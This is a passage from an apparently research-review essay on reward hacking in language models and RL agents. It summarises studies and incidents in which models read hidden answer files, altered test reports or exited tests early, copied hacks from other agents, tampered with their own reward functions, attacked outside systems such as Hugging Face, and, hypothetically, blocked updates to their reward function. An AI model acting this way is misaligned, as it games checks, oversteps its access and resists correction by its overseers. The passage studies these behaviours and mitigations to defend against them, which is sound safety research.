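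One of the games was Wordle, in which the player has a few guesses to find a five-letter word. The researchers put the secret word in a file and made it harder to find over six levels. At the easiest level, they told the model where the file was. At the next, they didn't tell the model, but they left the file among some decoys in the folder where the model started, so one command would list it. At higher levels they moved it to deeper folders, and at the hardest they also encrypted it. Each of five models did 30 runs per level.

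Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file every time the researchers told them where it was, but never at any other level. Lack of ability is unlikely to explain the difference between the two easiest levels, since a model that can open a file can also list a folder. GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also cheated less as the file became harder to find.

The zeros don't prove that a model never reads the file. One that reads it in 5% of runs has about a 21% chance of not reading it in any of 30 runs. In the wider benchmark, which hides answers in eleven games, Qwen read them in 12% of runs and Kimi in 1.8%, so both sometimes look for the answers without a hint.

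A bigger problem is that a model might take directions to the file as permission to read it. To separate the effect of knowing where the file is from the effect of seeming to have permission, researchers could tell some models where the file is while forbidding all cheating, and give others only the ban. Roth and colleagues tested bans but didn't vary what the models knew about the file. In Wordle and two puzzles, all five models cheated less when the prompt told them to follow the rules, and even less when it explicitly forbade hacking, though cheating never stopped completely. Increasing the pressure, which included threatening to replace any model that failed, made little difference, though Claude and Gemini cheated less.

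Gemini's reasoning in one Wordle game shows how a model can know about a shortcut and decline it. Gemini had found that when a guess was too short, the program filled it in with letters from the secret word. Gemini ruled out this trick because it broke the rules, but then began to investigate where the program stored the word.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a similar contrast in a less controlled comparison (*Recent frontier models are reward hacking*, 2025). OpenAI's o3 hacked in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on another task set, HCAST. On RE-Bench, o3 could see the whole scoring function. METR suggests that this made the function easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea, so seeing the function could have raised both o3's awareness of the shortcut and its ability to use it. The two sets also contain different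 tasks, and METR's comparison can't rule this out as the cause of the gap.

Researchers can also change what a model believes through training instead of the prompt. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tune models on synthetic documents to give them contrasting beliefs, then use those beliefs to measure reward-seeking. A belief learned in training should seem less like permission to take a shortcut than directions in a prompt would, but the extra training could change the model in other ways.

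### Finding a shortcut over ten games

Roth and colleagues also had the five models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of the earlier games. Each model did 20 of these runs. GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found and read the answer file in some runs, often only after several games, but Qwen and Kimi never did.

Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again in the same run, much more often than it cheated overall. The researchers call hacking "addictive", but they only compared games that followed a hack with games in general. They didn't intervene to make some models hack and others not, so the difference could arise because some runs were more prone to hacking for other reasons.

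For example, suppose a model is inclined to hack in half of its runs, where it hacks 90% of games, and never hacks in the other half. Its overall rate is 45% and its rate after an earlier hack is 90%, even though no hack has affected a later game. But 90% of the runs where it is inclined to hack would have a hack in the first game. The real models often started later, which suggests that something changed during the run.

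The simplest explanation is that the model learned where the file was. If it has a 20% chance of finding the file in each game and always uses the file once it has found it, it cheats in about 64% of games overall and in 100% of games after the first hack, even though its inclination to cheat never changes. Gemini's reasoning in one run fits this explanation, since it recalled using a file in the previous game and checked whether the same approach would work again.

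So an early hack may well cause later ones by giving the model information. To test whether it also makes the model more willing to cheat, researchers could move the file after every game and see whether models that had already cheated searched harder for it. They could also put the same directions to the file in two models' memories but include a record of a successful hack in only one.

The software records a hack whenever a model reads the answer file, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may open it out of curiosity. A model's first hack might therefore be exploratory, and its later ones planned.

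### Copying shortcuts from other agents

A model can also learn about a shortcut from another model's work. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues at Meta (a different team from the one at Anthropic that tested pro-hacking documents) studied this in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026). They trained two small models to cheat on programming tests, using synthetic documents and reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly altered the test report, and Gemma-3-12B mostly ended the tests early.

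The researchers then gave programs written by the cheating models to 14 other models, without training them on those programs. Each model saw three, five or ten programs, described as its team's past work, that had passed the tests for other problems. It then wrote programs for 163 problems. A program counted as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the flawed tests and failed a stricter check.

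The table gives the percentage of programs that were hacks after a model had seen ten examples.

| Model | Altered test report | Early exit | Early exit, copied six times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 18.6 | 43.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 14.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 15.6 | 87.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 12.1 | 24.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

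For comparison, the researchers repeated the test with programs from versions of the two small models that had received only the documents or only the reinforcement learning. With these programs, the 14 models hacked at most 2.1% of the time. Seeing the hacks therefore caused the copying. The experiment on ten games of Wordle could not establish this.

It is less clear why seeing the examples mattered. They contained the idea, working code and evidence that the team had accepted such programs before. Strong models may well have known about these tricks already, so the evidence of acceptance may have mattered most for them.

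The last column of the table supports this. The researchers showed Gemma's programs to Gemini 3.1 Pro and had it write its own, then showed those to a fresh copy of Gemini, and so on, for six rounds in total. They used problems that Gemini failed at least half the time. Over the rounds, the comments in the programs justified ending the tests early more often and more persuasively, and the trick increasingly appeared inside normal-looking code. Most of the other models tested hacked more after seeing the final programs than after seeing Gemma's originals. Both sets of examples revealed the same trick, so the later set probably made it seem more acceptable, or easier to fit into a real program.

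GPT-5.5 hardly ever copied a hack on its first attempt. When that attempt failed, the researchers returned the error report and let it try again, for up to eight rounds. After seeing ten examples of altered test reports, it hacked at least once in 24.9% of these cases. It could evidently recognize and carry out the hack from the start, but became more likely to use it after failing. The 24.9% covers several attempts at problems it had already got wrong, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.4% in the table.

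Some models responded more to instructions than to examples. Llama 3.3 70B never copied the altered test report from ten examples, but with one attempt per problem, it hacked on 16.0% of problems when following a plan written by the cheating Qwen model. Claude Opus 4.7 hacked on 6.4% with such a plan. Neither model hacked when the plan came from an ordinary version of Qwen. A plan can make up for a lack of ability by explaining what to do, but it can also make a hack seem like part of the task.

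Hu and colleagues also compared prompts that described the tricks neutrally, permitted them or forbade them. They did this only during reinforcement learning, so the comparison shows how models learn to hack, not how they respond to permission once trained. All four models they trained learned to hack under every prompt. Forbidding the tricks only delayed hacking and somewhat reduced it, much as Golechha and colleagues had found.

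Afterwards, the researchers questioned one of these models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, whose training prompt had said that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use such hacks. It still identified them as reward hacks in multiple-choice questions, but when asked about using them itself, it often answered that they prevented reward hacking. The model could therefore recognize what the hacks did, but didn't reliably apply this to its own actions.

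### When models don't know what earns reward

Models can also earn reward in unintended ways without knowing they are taking a shortcut. The AI Safety Gridworlds are small puzzles from 2017 that have two scores, the reward the agent observes and a hidden score for how well it did what the designers wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned these puzzles into text and tested GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini, and the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-235B. Their prompts showed the grid and the available moves but left out the goal, the rewards and any safety rules, partly because the models might have read about the puzzles in training.

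In a puzzle called Absent Supervisor, taking a short route always lowers the hidden score but lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5 mini averaged 28.09 in observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden score. All four models preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was there, so they showed no sign of taking advantage of the supervisor's absence, even though they benefited from it.

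Good scores can be just as misleading. In another puzzle, the Thinking version of Qwen scored highly for not resisting interruption, but only because it mistook the square that shut it down for an item to collect.

In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps but earns reward for stepping onto arrow squares. GPT-5 mini moved back and forth between two squares and got a hidden score of 12.66, while the Thinking version of Qwen completed laps and got 48.42. The Instruct version scored −9.06. When the researchers told it to complete laps, its score rose to 21.96, just over halfway to the Thinking version's score.

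Çağatan and Zhao conclude that an unclear task isn't the main cause of the failures, because the Thinking version worked out the goal for itself. Knowing the goal did make a large difference for the Instruct version, though. They varied what the models knew about the task rather than about a shortcut, so the study doesn't isolate whether knowing about a shortcut would lead a model to cheat.

They also trained smaller Qwen models on the puzzles with reinforcement learning, which widened the gap between observed reward and the hidden score. Because they explored too little, the models settled on strategies that already earned reward before discovering the safer ones the designers wanted. A lack of exploration can also keep an agent from taking a shortcut, as when a robot never tries the button on the wall.

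### The same opportunities after different training

If models cheat at different rates when given the same opportunities, their training may be responsible. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models long tasks in data processing and programming. The prompts didn't mention shortcuts, but the models could discover some while they worked. In one task, o3 was supposed to search a large log for certain records. It found a folder of data meant for the grader and copied the answers in two steps, while an honest solution takes about eight.

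Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share an architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. V3 exploited shortcuts 0.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6%), and R1-Zero did so 13.9% of the time (10.0 to 18.5%).

Reinforcement learning may have made R1-Zero more inclined to cheat, more likely to look for flaws, or better at exploiting those it found. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models' training differed in more than the use of reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were also trained with reinforcement learning but scored 0%, so reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

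The exact percentages are also doubtful. Each model attempted ten versions of each type of task, and each version had six steps that the benchmark scored separately. One exploit in those 60 steps would give a rate of 1.7%, yet Thaman reports rates as low as 0.4% for V3 on one type of task. The overall gap between the two models is too large for such small discrepancies to explain.

Thaman also made the tasks harder to solve honestly while leaving the available shortcuts unchanged. All 13 models cheated more, with R1-Zero's rate rising to 22.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's to 1.8%. Harder work gives a model more reason to use a shortcut it has noticed. But the harder tasks also took more steps, about 23 instead of 12 for a typical honest solution, which gave the models more chances to notice a shortcut.

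Thaman restricted the files that models could read, checked each step and made the grader harder to fool, which together reduced the average rate of shortcut use from 6.5% to 0.8%. These changes affected both what the models could discover and whether the shortcuts would work. Restricting the files alone reduced the rate by 36.9%, but this too could remove the means of cheating as well as knowledge of the shortcuts.

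### The Hugging Face incident and Hacker-Opus

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August, found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

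If so, the attack resembles the test that Cohen expects an advanced agent to run, in which it interferes with its reward to learn where the reward comes from. But an agent might also want to understand a scorer so that it can cheat later, so curiosity and planning would be hard to tell apart here. There was also no comparison group of agents that already knew how the scorer worked, so we can't tell from this incident whether such agents would have behaved differently.

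Anthropic then tested whether a model that had learned to cheat in training would behave similarly. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model, Hacker-Opus, on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew were vulnerable to hacking. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Hacker-Opus attacked outside systems to look for the answers and tried to take over the grader. The model they started from made no unauthorised attacks in any of their simulations.

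In another simulation, Hacker-Opus could read notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus attacked anyway, after confirming that the target appeared real. The notes contained both the idea and a reason to reject it, so Hacker-Opus can't have taken them simply as permission. But it didn't need the notes to attack, since it also attacked in other simulations.

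The original model and Hacker-Opus have the same opportunities in these simulations, so the simulations mainly test how inclined each model is to use them, though training may also have made Hacker-Opus more capable. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind recent incidents. Their results show that such training can lead to attacks of this kind, but not that it led to the attack by OpenAI's agents.

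Hacker-Opus generally behaved well when there was no obvious grader. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, but Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader visible. This comparison changes what the model knows about a reward without changing its weights. It only partly isolates the effect of that knowledge, because the grader also gives the model something to gain, and the model may take the grader as a sign that it should do whatever scores well.

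### Models that edit their own reward

Hacker-Opus also tampered with its own reward function in a test that MindStudio, a software company, describes on its blog. Anthropic gave the model full access to a simulated version of the computer that was training it, where it could see the code that calculated its reward. The test was whether the model would use this access to tamper. Qi and colleagues' summary gives no figure for how often it did.

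In 2024, Denison and colleagues found a weaker form of this behaviour in the study where models rewrote their own reward functions in fewer than 1% of attempts. According to Anthropic, models that had learned to flatter users went on to alter a checklist to hide unfinished work, and models that had learned to alter the checklist sometimes went on to change their reward function. Some also altered a file to hide that change.

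These models could see and edit the code that set their reward, but they nearly always left it alone. They had never earned a reward by tampering with that code, so when they first did it, they were extending what they had learned from other shortcuts.

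## Whether limiting knowledge of reward prevents the shortcut

Designers might prevent an agent from tampering with its reward by limiting what it knows. They could hide the reward signal, keep the details of the grader secret, or filter texts about cheating out of the agent's training data. They could also stop the agent from valuing the idea of reward.

### Hiding the reward signal

A commenter on one of Byrnes's posts suggested leaving the reward signal out of the world model's inputs. People are clearly aware of reward, so the brain presumably feeds that signal into its world model, but an engineer could omit the connection. The robot's learning rule would still receive the reward, while its world model would receive only what the sensors pick up, such as the can dropping and the person's hand moving to the wall. The robot would then have no variable for its own reward, so a desire for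 reward would have nothing to attach to.

Limiting the robot's knowledge of reward would prevent it from planning to press the button for reward, at least for a while, but it could still press the button by accident. If the epsilon-greedy robot hits the button while reaching for a can, the learning rule raises the estimated value of pressing by the usual amount, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether the robot can observe the reward. After enough accidents, the robot would have a habit of pressing the button without knowing where the habit came from.

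Language models often already train in roughly this condition. GRPO uses the reward to calculate each rollout's advantage, and the model doesn't need to see the reward. GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 learned to hack under this kind of training.

Hiding the reward discourages some exploratory trials but not others. A UCB rule would still send the robot to the button, because the rule's bonus depends on how often the robot has pressed it. But a planner that had heard about reward and aimed to get it would have much less reason to test the button. In the earlier calculation, a robot with 100 steps left should test a button with only a 1.5% chance of working, because it would learn from one press whether to continue. If it can't see the reward, it learns nothing from a press, so each press is worthwhile only if the chance that the button works is above 60%.

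But agents sometimes need to see their rewards to do their work. The recurrent network that chose between two arms could switch after a few failures only because it had a record of past rewards. Without that record, and with no other sign of which arm gave rewards, it would need more training after each swap.

The commenter called this arrangement unstable because an agent might inspect its own running program and find the variable. They preferred to write the value function by hand, which changes what the agent wants rather than what it knows.

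### Fixing the value of reward at neutral

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* suggests removing the agent's desire for the reward signal while leaving its knowledge in place. Engineers would use tools that read a model's internal activity to find the concept of "the reward signal itself" in the agent's world model, then fix its value at neutral. The robot could still predict exactly what the button does, but the thought of getting a reward would add nothing to a plan's score.

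The effect of the lock depends on when engineers apply it. The robot that learned ten tasks with the idea of reward in mind ended up valuing reward at 0.91 and each task at 0.09. If engineers lock the idea of reward at 0 from the start, none of the credit goes to it, and each task ends up worth 1. If they wait until training is over, the tasks are still worth only 0.09 each, and the robot has little reason to do anything until further rewards raise those values.

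The lock doesn't protect the robot after an accidental press. If the robot has both the button and its own reward in mind, and both start at 0, each would normally end at 0.5. With the reward locked, the button takes all the credit:

δ = 1 − (w₁ + 0)

so its value w₁ rises to 1.

The lock also doesn't cover related ideas. A robot that has watched a thousand presses may have come to value the button going down, which is enough to motivate a planned press. A language model has many such ideas, including scores, grades and passing tests. Engineers would have to find all of them, and locking the value of passing tests could also remove a reason to write correct code. Byrnes offers the lock only as one of several things to try.

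### Filtering out texts about hacking

A developer could also withhold know-how by removing descriptions of reward hacking from the pretraining data. The best evidence that filtering can withhold know-how comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter discarded any document that contained two or more terms from a long list, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents.

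Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated ability. The models also substantially resisted attempts to teach them the missing material over as many as 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

But the filtered models could use the missing knowledge once they were given it. The researchers tested them on 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert to answer alone but easy with the abstract of a particular paper, and the models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Similarly, a coding model that had never read about overwriting tests could learn the trick from the files it was working on. In Anthropic's experiment with Haiku, comments in the grading code described the loophole.

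O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic language. Reward hacking involves both. An obscure flaw in one company's grader is a precise fact, and a filter could probably remove mentions of it from the training data. But most of the hacks that models have used misuse ordinary programming techniques. A model that didn't know how to end a program early, or how to define when two objects count as equal, would be a worse programmer. A model with this knowledge can combine it into a hack that no document describes, much as Yudelson and Ivanov's models found a trick that the researchers had not foreseen.

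O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching false information. They had another model rewrite the biology documents with errors, then trained on the results. This did no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers speculate that even inaccurate documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

### Withholding details of the grader

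An agent could know a lot about hacking in general and still not know how its current task is scored. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured what happens when a model can't see the tests. They altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. In one problem, the instructions implied an answer of 2 but the test required 3. They told the models to follow the instructions and not to change the tests, so a program could pass only by cheating.

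When GPT-5 could read and edit the tests for tasks from real software projects, it cheated on 76% of the tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but it also made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks, presumably because the tests contained details about what a correct program should do.

The drop in cheating doesn't show that the models had become less inclined to cheat. A model that can't see that the test requires 3 is unlikely to output 3, however strongly it is inclined to cheat.

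Letting the models read the tests but not change them restored their performance on the solvable tasks. Read-only access worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. A model could still use its knowledge of the tests to write a program that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, or to redefine what counts as equal.

Zhong and colleagues also reduced cheating while still letting the models read the tests. When the models could report a faulty task to a human and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate on the self-contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. On simpler problems, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. The high rates had therefore depended on more than knowing how to cheat.

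The table sets the four proposals against the three kinds of first trial.

| Proposal | Accidental trial | Exploratory trial | Planned trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the reward signal | Unchanged | Unchanged for rules that count visits, rarer for planners that test | Prevented until the agent infers what earns reward |
| Fix the value of reward at neutral | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged | Prevented if the agent wants reward itself, but not if it wants the button pressed |
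| Filter out texts about hacking | Rarer for complicated tricks, little changed for simple ones | Fewer tricks come to mind | Delayed until the agent reads about a trick or works one out |
| Withhold details of the grader | Rarer if the shortcut depends on those details | May increase, because there is more to find out | Delayed until feedback or code reveals the details |

The bottom row includes a possible increase because agents that explore in order to learn still have a reason to probe the grader when it is kept secret. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack is consistent with this possibility but doesn't establish it.

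### How the knowledge comes back

An agent that can't observe its reward may be able to work out what earns it. Suppose the robot keeps a log of its behaviour and understands that training strengthens rewarded actions. It notices that habits it practised while the person was at the wall have become stronger, and those it practised when the room was empty have faded. It can conclude that something at the wall leads to reward, and the button is an obvious candidate. It could then plan a first press without having observed any reward.

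The robot could also learn this way after pressing the button by accident. If it pressed the button 17 times in its first thousand steps and 60 times in the next thousand, chance alone would almost never produce such an increase. The robot could infer that the presses had probably earned reward, even though its world model never received the reward.

A language model trained on text about machine learning may have learned that developers often score programs by running tests. From this general knowledge, it can infer that hidden tests might exist before it sees any sign of them. Filtering out documents about reward hacking would not prevent this inference unless the filter also removed much of what the model learns about machine learning and software testing.

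An agent that can read the code that calculates its reward doesn't have to infer how the reward works. Giving its world model no input for reward is therefore little protection if the agent can open that file, as Denison and colleagues' models could. Thaman's restrictions on which files models could read reduced shortcut use, so limiting access can help even when it doesn't stop every shortcut.

Feedback during a task gradually reveals what a grader will accept. In the example where the test requires 3, a model that couldn't see the test but learned which case had failed might find the answer in a few guesses. Zhong and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attempts on models that could see the tests. On average, allowing several submissions with feedback raised success on solvable tasks from 80% to 83%, and cheating on the self-contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. The increase in cheating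 can't come only from learning what the tests contained. Zhong and colleagues suggest that failure may make a model more inclined to cheat. Removing the feedback would therefore reduce cheating somewhat, but models would also solve fewer tasks honestly.

### Changing what a model expects AI systems to do

A document about reward hacking can teach a model how to hack and also suggest that hacking is what AI systems do. Filtering out such documents removes both influences at once. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied the second influence in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed mainly in their training text about AI. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios involving matters such as deception, avoiding shutdown and gaining power. Each scenario offered one action that fitted the developers' intentions and one that didn't,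 which they call misaligned.

| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices on topics the added documents covered | Misaligned choices on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Every question described both actions, so no model could avoid the bad one through ignorance. The differences must therefore come mostly from what the models expected an AI assistant to do, not from gaps in their knowledge. Adding good examples, about 1% of the training text, worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone.

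Many of the added stories describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. Tice and colleagues point out that the filtered model had seen little or nothing about how an AI should behave in such a situation. On this evidence, a model may refuse more reliably if it has read about such situations.

The effect lasted through the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one that had also read the good examples. Adding those examples lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. But the models were small and chose between written options, and none of them went through the reinforcement learning on programming tasks that teaches models to hack.

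OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, included that stage. OpenAI trained three copies of a model similar to o4-mini: one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' stories about well-behaved AI, one on the same number about badly behaved AI, and one on neither. It then used reinforcement learning on mathematics and code to teach all three to reason. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies still differed in the expected direction, but by less.

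In tests where the models had to act, the three copies no longer differed significantly on average. These tests included programming problems that no honest solution could satisfy, such as ones that demanded an impossibly short program. In conversation, both sorts of story often helped somewhat, and OpenAI suggests that reading about the subject at all may have made it more prominent to the model. OpenAI added the stories only after ordinary pretraining, so the effect might have lasted longer if it had used more of them or added them earlier.

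Training a model directly on good character had similarly mixed results. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that such training reduced hacking by GPT-OSS 20b on short tasks whose prompts revealed a flawed scoring rule, such as a grader that scored a thank-you note by counting phrases like "grateful". The training made little difference on the software tasks from ImpossibleBench.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with faulty tests. They hoped that a model with this belief could learn to hack without starting to misbehave in other ways.

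The model seemed to adopt the belief, since it spoke well of reward hacking and held to this view when challenged. But it learned to hack sooner than a model that had not read the documents, with nearly every run hacking after 10 to 15 steps. It also behaved worse in other respects, with runs scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs without the documents. A prompt during training that called hacking acceptable did prevent hacking from leading to this wider misbehaviour.

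Jose and Stastny attribute the earlier hacking to both the facts in the documents and their approving tone. The prompts used in training already gave hints about the hacks, so the tone may have mattered more. If so, filtering out the technical details but not the approval would leave much of the problem unsolved.

Other documents did shape later learning as intended. When Jose and Stastny used documents to link reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, models that then learned to hack gave more answers that judged actions this way. Jose and Stastny think documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an existing one, such as the one between hacking and bad behaviour in general. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also found that documents about how a model should behave can determine which values it learns from later training,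 even when that training is identical. Developers can evidently influence a model's expectations, but they can't assume that a model that gives the right answers about hacking will resist learning to hack.

### Letting the agent understand the button first

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner recommends keeping the reward button away from an AI until the AI can model what a press would do to it, which is close to the opposite of secrecy. He compares this to keeping cocaine out of a crib until the child can understand addiction.

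His policy first withholds access, then later relies on the agent's wish to preserve its goals. On this view, a robot that doesn't know about the reward can't foresee how a press would change its values, so it has no reason to keep its arm away from the wall.

A simple calculation shows when each policy is safer. Let A be the chance that an uninformed robot takes the shortcut by accident at some point in training. An informed robot has a probability g of wanting to avoid the shortcut, and otherwise takes it on purpose. Even if it wants to avoid the shortcut, it still has a chance B of taking it by accident. Informing the robot is safer when

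1 − g + gB < A

which means

g > (1 − A) / (1 − B)

If knowledge doesn't help the robot avoid accidents, then B equals A and informing the robot is never safer. This is true of an epsilon-greedy robot, because its random actions don't depend on what it knows. Turner's policy therefore requires an agent that can decide what to explore.

Suppose a robot that knows about a shortcut triggers it by accident a tenth as often as one that doesn't. If an uninformed robot hits the button in one attempt out of a thousand and makes a thousand attempts, informing it is safer when g, the probability that it would refuse the shortcut, is above about 41%. With five thousand attempts, an uninformed robot is almost certain to press the button, and the threshold falls to about 1%. For the five-step rewiring, with odds of 1 in 10 billion per attempt and a million attempts, the threshold is about 99.99%. Secrecy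 therefore helps mainly with complicated shortcuts, which a robot is unlikely to find by accident.

These figures assume that the uninformed robot never learns of the shortcut. If it is likely to work out the shortcut anyway, secrecy only postpones the planned trial. The delay can still be useful if the robot learns to value its task in the meantime, but it can be harmful if the robot instead learns to do whatever gets the button pressed.

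Current language models don't fit Turner's policy well. They read about reward in pretraining, so they learn about it before they form the values this knowledge is supposed to protect. They also sample their actions at random, which limits their control over exploration. Golechha and colleagues' models knew about the tricks from their prompt and still learned to use them.

An informed agent may also try to prevent value changes that its designers want. Byrnes still thinks keeping an agent unaware of its situation is less promising than getting it to endorse how its learning rule changes its desires.

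Designers can withhold some facts and share others. A coding agent needs to know what a correct program should do, but it rarely needs the answer key or permission to edit the tests. Hiding the tests also removes some useful information, but clearer instructions could replace part of it. Separating useful knowledge from knowledge of shortcuts is much harder when an agent's job is to write or repair graders, since it can't do that work without knowing how graders fail.

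## Designs that make a known shortcut unattractive

An agent that repairs graders has to understand shortcuts, so its designers may need to change how it evaluates them instead of hiding them from it. A reward-maximising planner takes a shortcut because it ranks plans by the reward signal it predicts it will receive. Several proposed agents rank plans by other criteria.

### Scoring predicted futures with a fixed function

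In 2011 the researcher Daniel Dewey described an agent called an observation-utility maximiser. According to Everitt and colleagues, it maximises a function of its whole history of actions and observations. If U is that function and h is the history a plan would produce, the agent picks

π* = argmax E[ U(h) | π ]

Suppose the robot's U adds 1 whenever its camera shows a can dropping into the bin. The robot predicts that pressing the button 100 times would bring a reward of 100, but that its camera would show a gripper on a button and no falling cans, so that future scores 0 under U. If binning would put 60 cans in the bin over the same period, it scores 60, and the robot keeps binning.

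This works only if the utility function U doesn't refer to the reward channel. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives an example of a utility function that counts whatever the reward sensor reports. An agent with that function would fix the sensor at its maximum, just as a reward maximiser would.

The robot could also tape a picture of a falling can over its lens, which is a simple kind of delusion box. Since U can depend on the robot's actions, it could in principle give no credit after the robot has reached for the tape. Everitt and colleagues point out that if a fixed policy reliably does the task, there is a function that gives credit only for following that policy. But anyone able to write such a function could usually program the policy directly.

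Hibbard proposed scoring the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. A robot that has taped a picture over its lens still believes that the can is on the floor, so it gets no reward for the picture. The scoring function has to interpret those beliefs correctly, however. Suppose the robot's world model represents 90% confidence that a can is in the bin as (0.9, 0.1), and after further training represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A function that still uses the first number would then reward the robot for leaving cans on the floor.

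### When the scoring function can change

Designers will want to correct a function that turns out to be wrong, so it can't stay fixed forever. If the robot can edit the file that holds the function, it has a new shortcut. Everitt and colleagues compare two ways of adding up future rewards. In both, sₜ is the state at step t, θₜ is the version of the reward function in force at that step, and k is the present step:

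ordinary planner: Σ R(sₜ; θₜ)

current-function planner: Σ R(sₜ; θₖ)

Suppose the robot considers rewriting the file so that standing still gives a reward of 100 per step. An ordinary planner uses the new file to score 100 steps of standing still and gets 10,000. A current-function planner scores the same steps with the present file and gets 0, because no cans reach the bin. Everitt and colleagues trace current-function planning to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code.

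The robot may still have a reason to protect the file. Suppose it bins one can per step and has 100 steps left, and a person is about to replace the file with one that rewards collecting bottles. Bolting the door would take five steps. A robot that foresees how the new file would change its behaviour expects to bin 95 cans if it bolts the door and almost none if it doesn't, so it bolts the door.

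Everitt and colleagues remove this incentive by having the robot plan as if it would keep collecting cans whatever happened to the file. Under that assumption, bolting the door would leave the robot with five fewer cans and no benefit. After the update, the robot collects bottles.

They illustrate the difference with a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary planner sets the function to reward both and collects both. A current-function planner that foresees how a correction would change its behaviour avoids the user and gathers rocks. One that ignores this change passes the user and gathers diamonds.

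The results depend on assumptions that might fail outside the grid. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the robot's file, the robot might edit it to convince them that it would cooperate. A robot that ignores changes to its reward function also has no reason to protect that function from accidental damage. Both robots would keep tipping out the bin and refilling it if the present function rewards that.

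### Learning from reward without trying to raise it

Engineers use rewards because it is difficult to write a good utility function by hand. Everitt and Hutter's alternative, value reinforcement learning, treats each reward as evidence about an unknown utility function u that describes what people want. They prove that this change by itself does not alter the agent's choices. An agent that maximises expected utility in this way still acts like an ordinary reward maximiser, because it can influence the evidence it receives.

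In their chess example, the agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth 1. It can lose on purpose and set its reward sensor to report 1. It would then take the report as proof that losing was good, so it expects a utility of 1 from this plan.

To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter restrict which actions the agent may consider. The agent has two probabilities for each reward r in each state s. B(r | s) is the probability that its sensor will report r, and C(r | s) is the probability that the state is really worth r, given its beliefs about u. The agent may take an action only if

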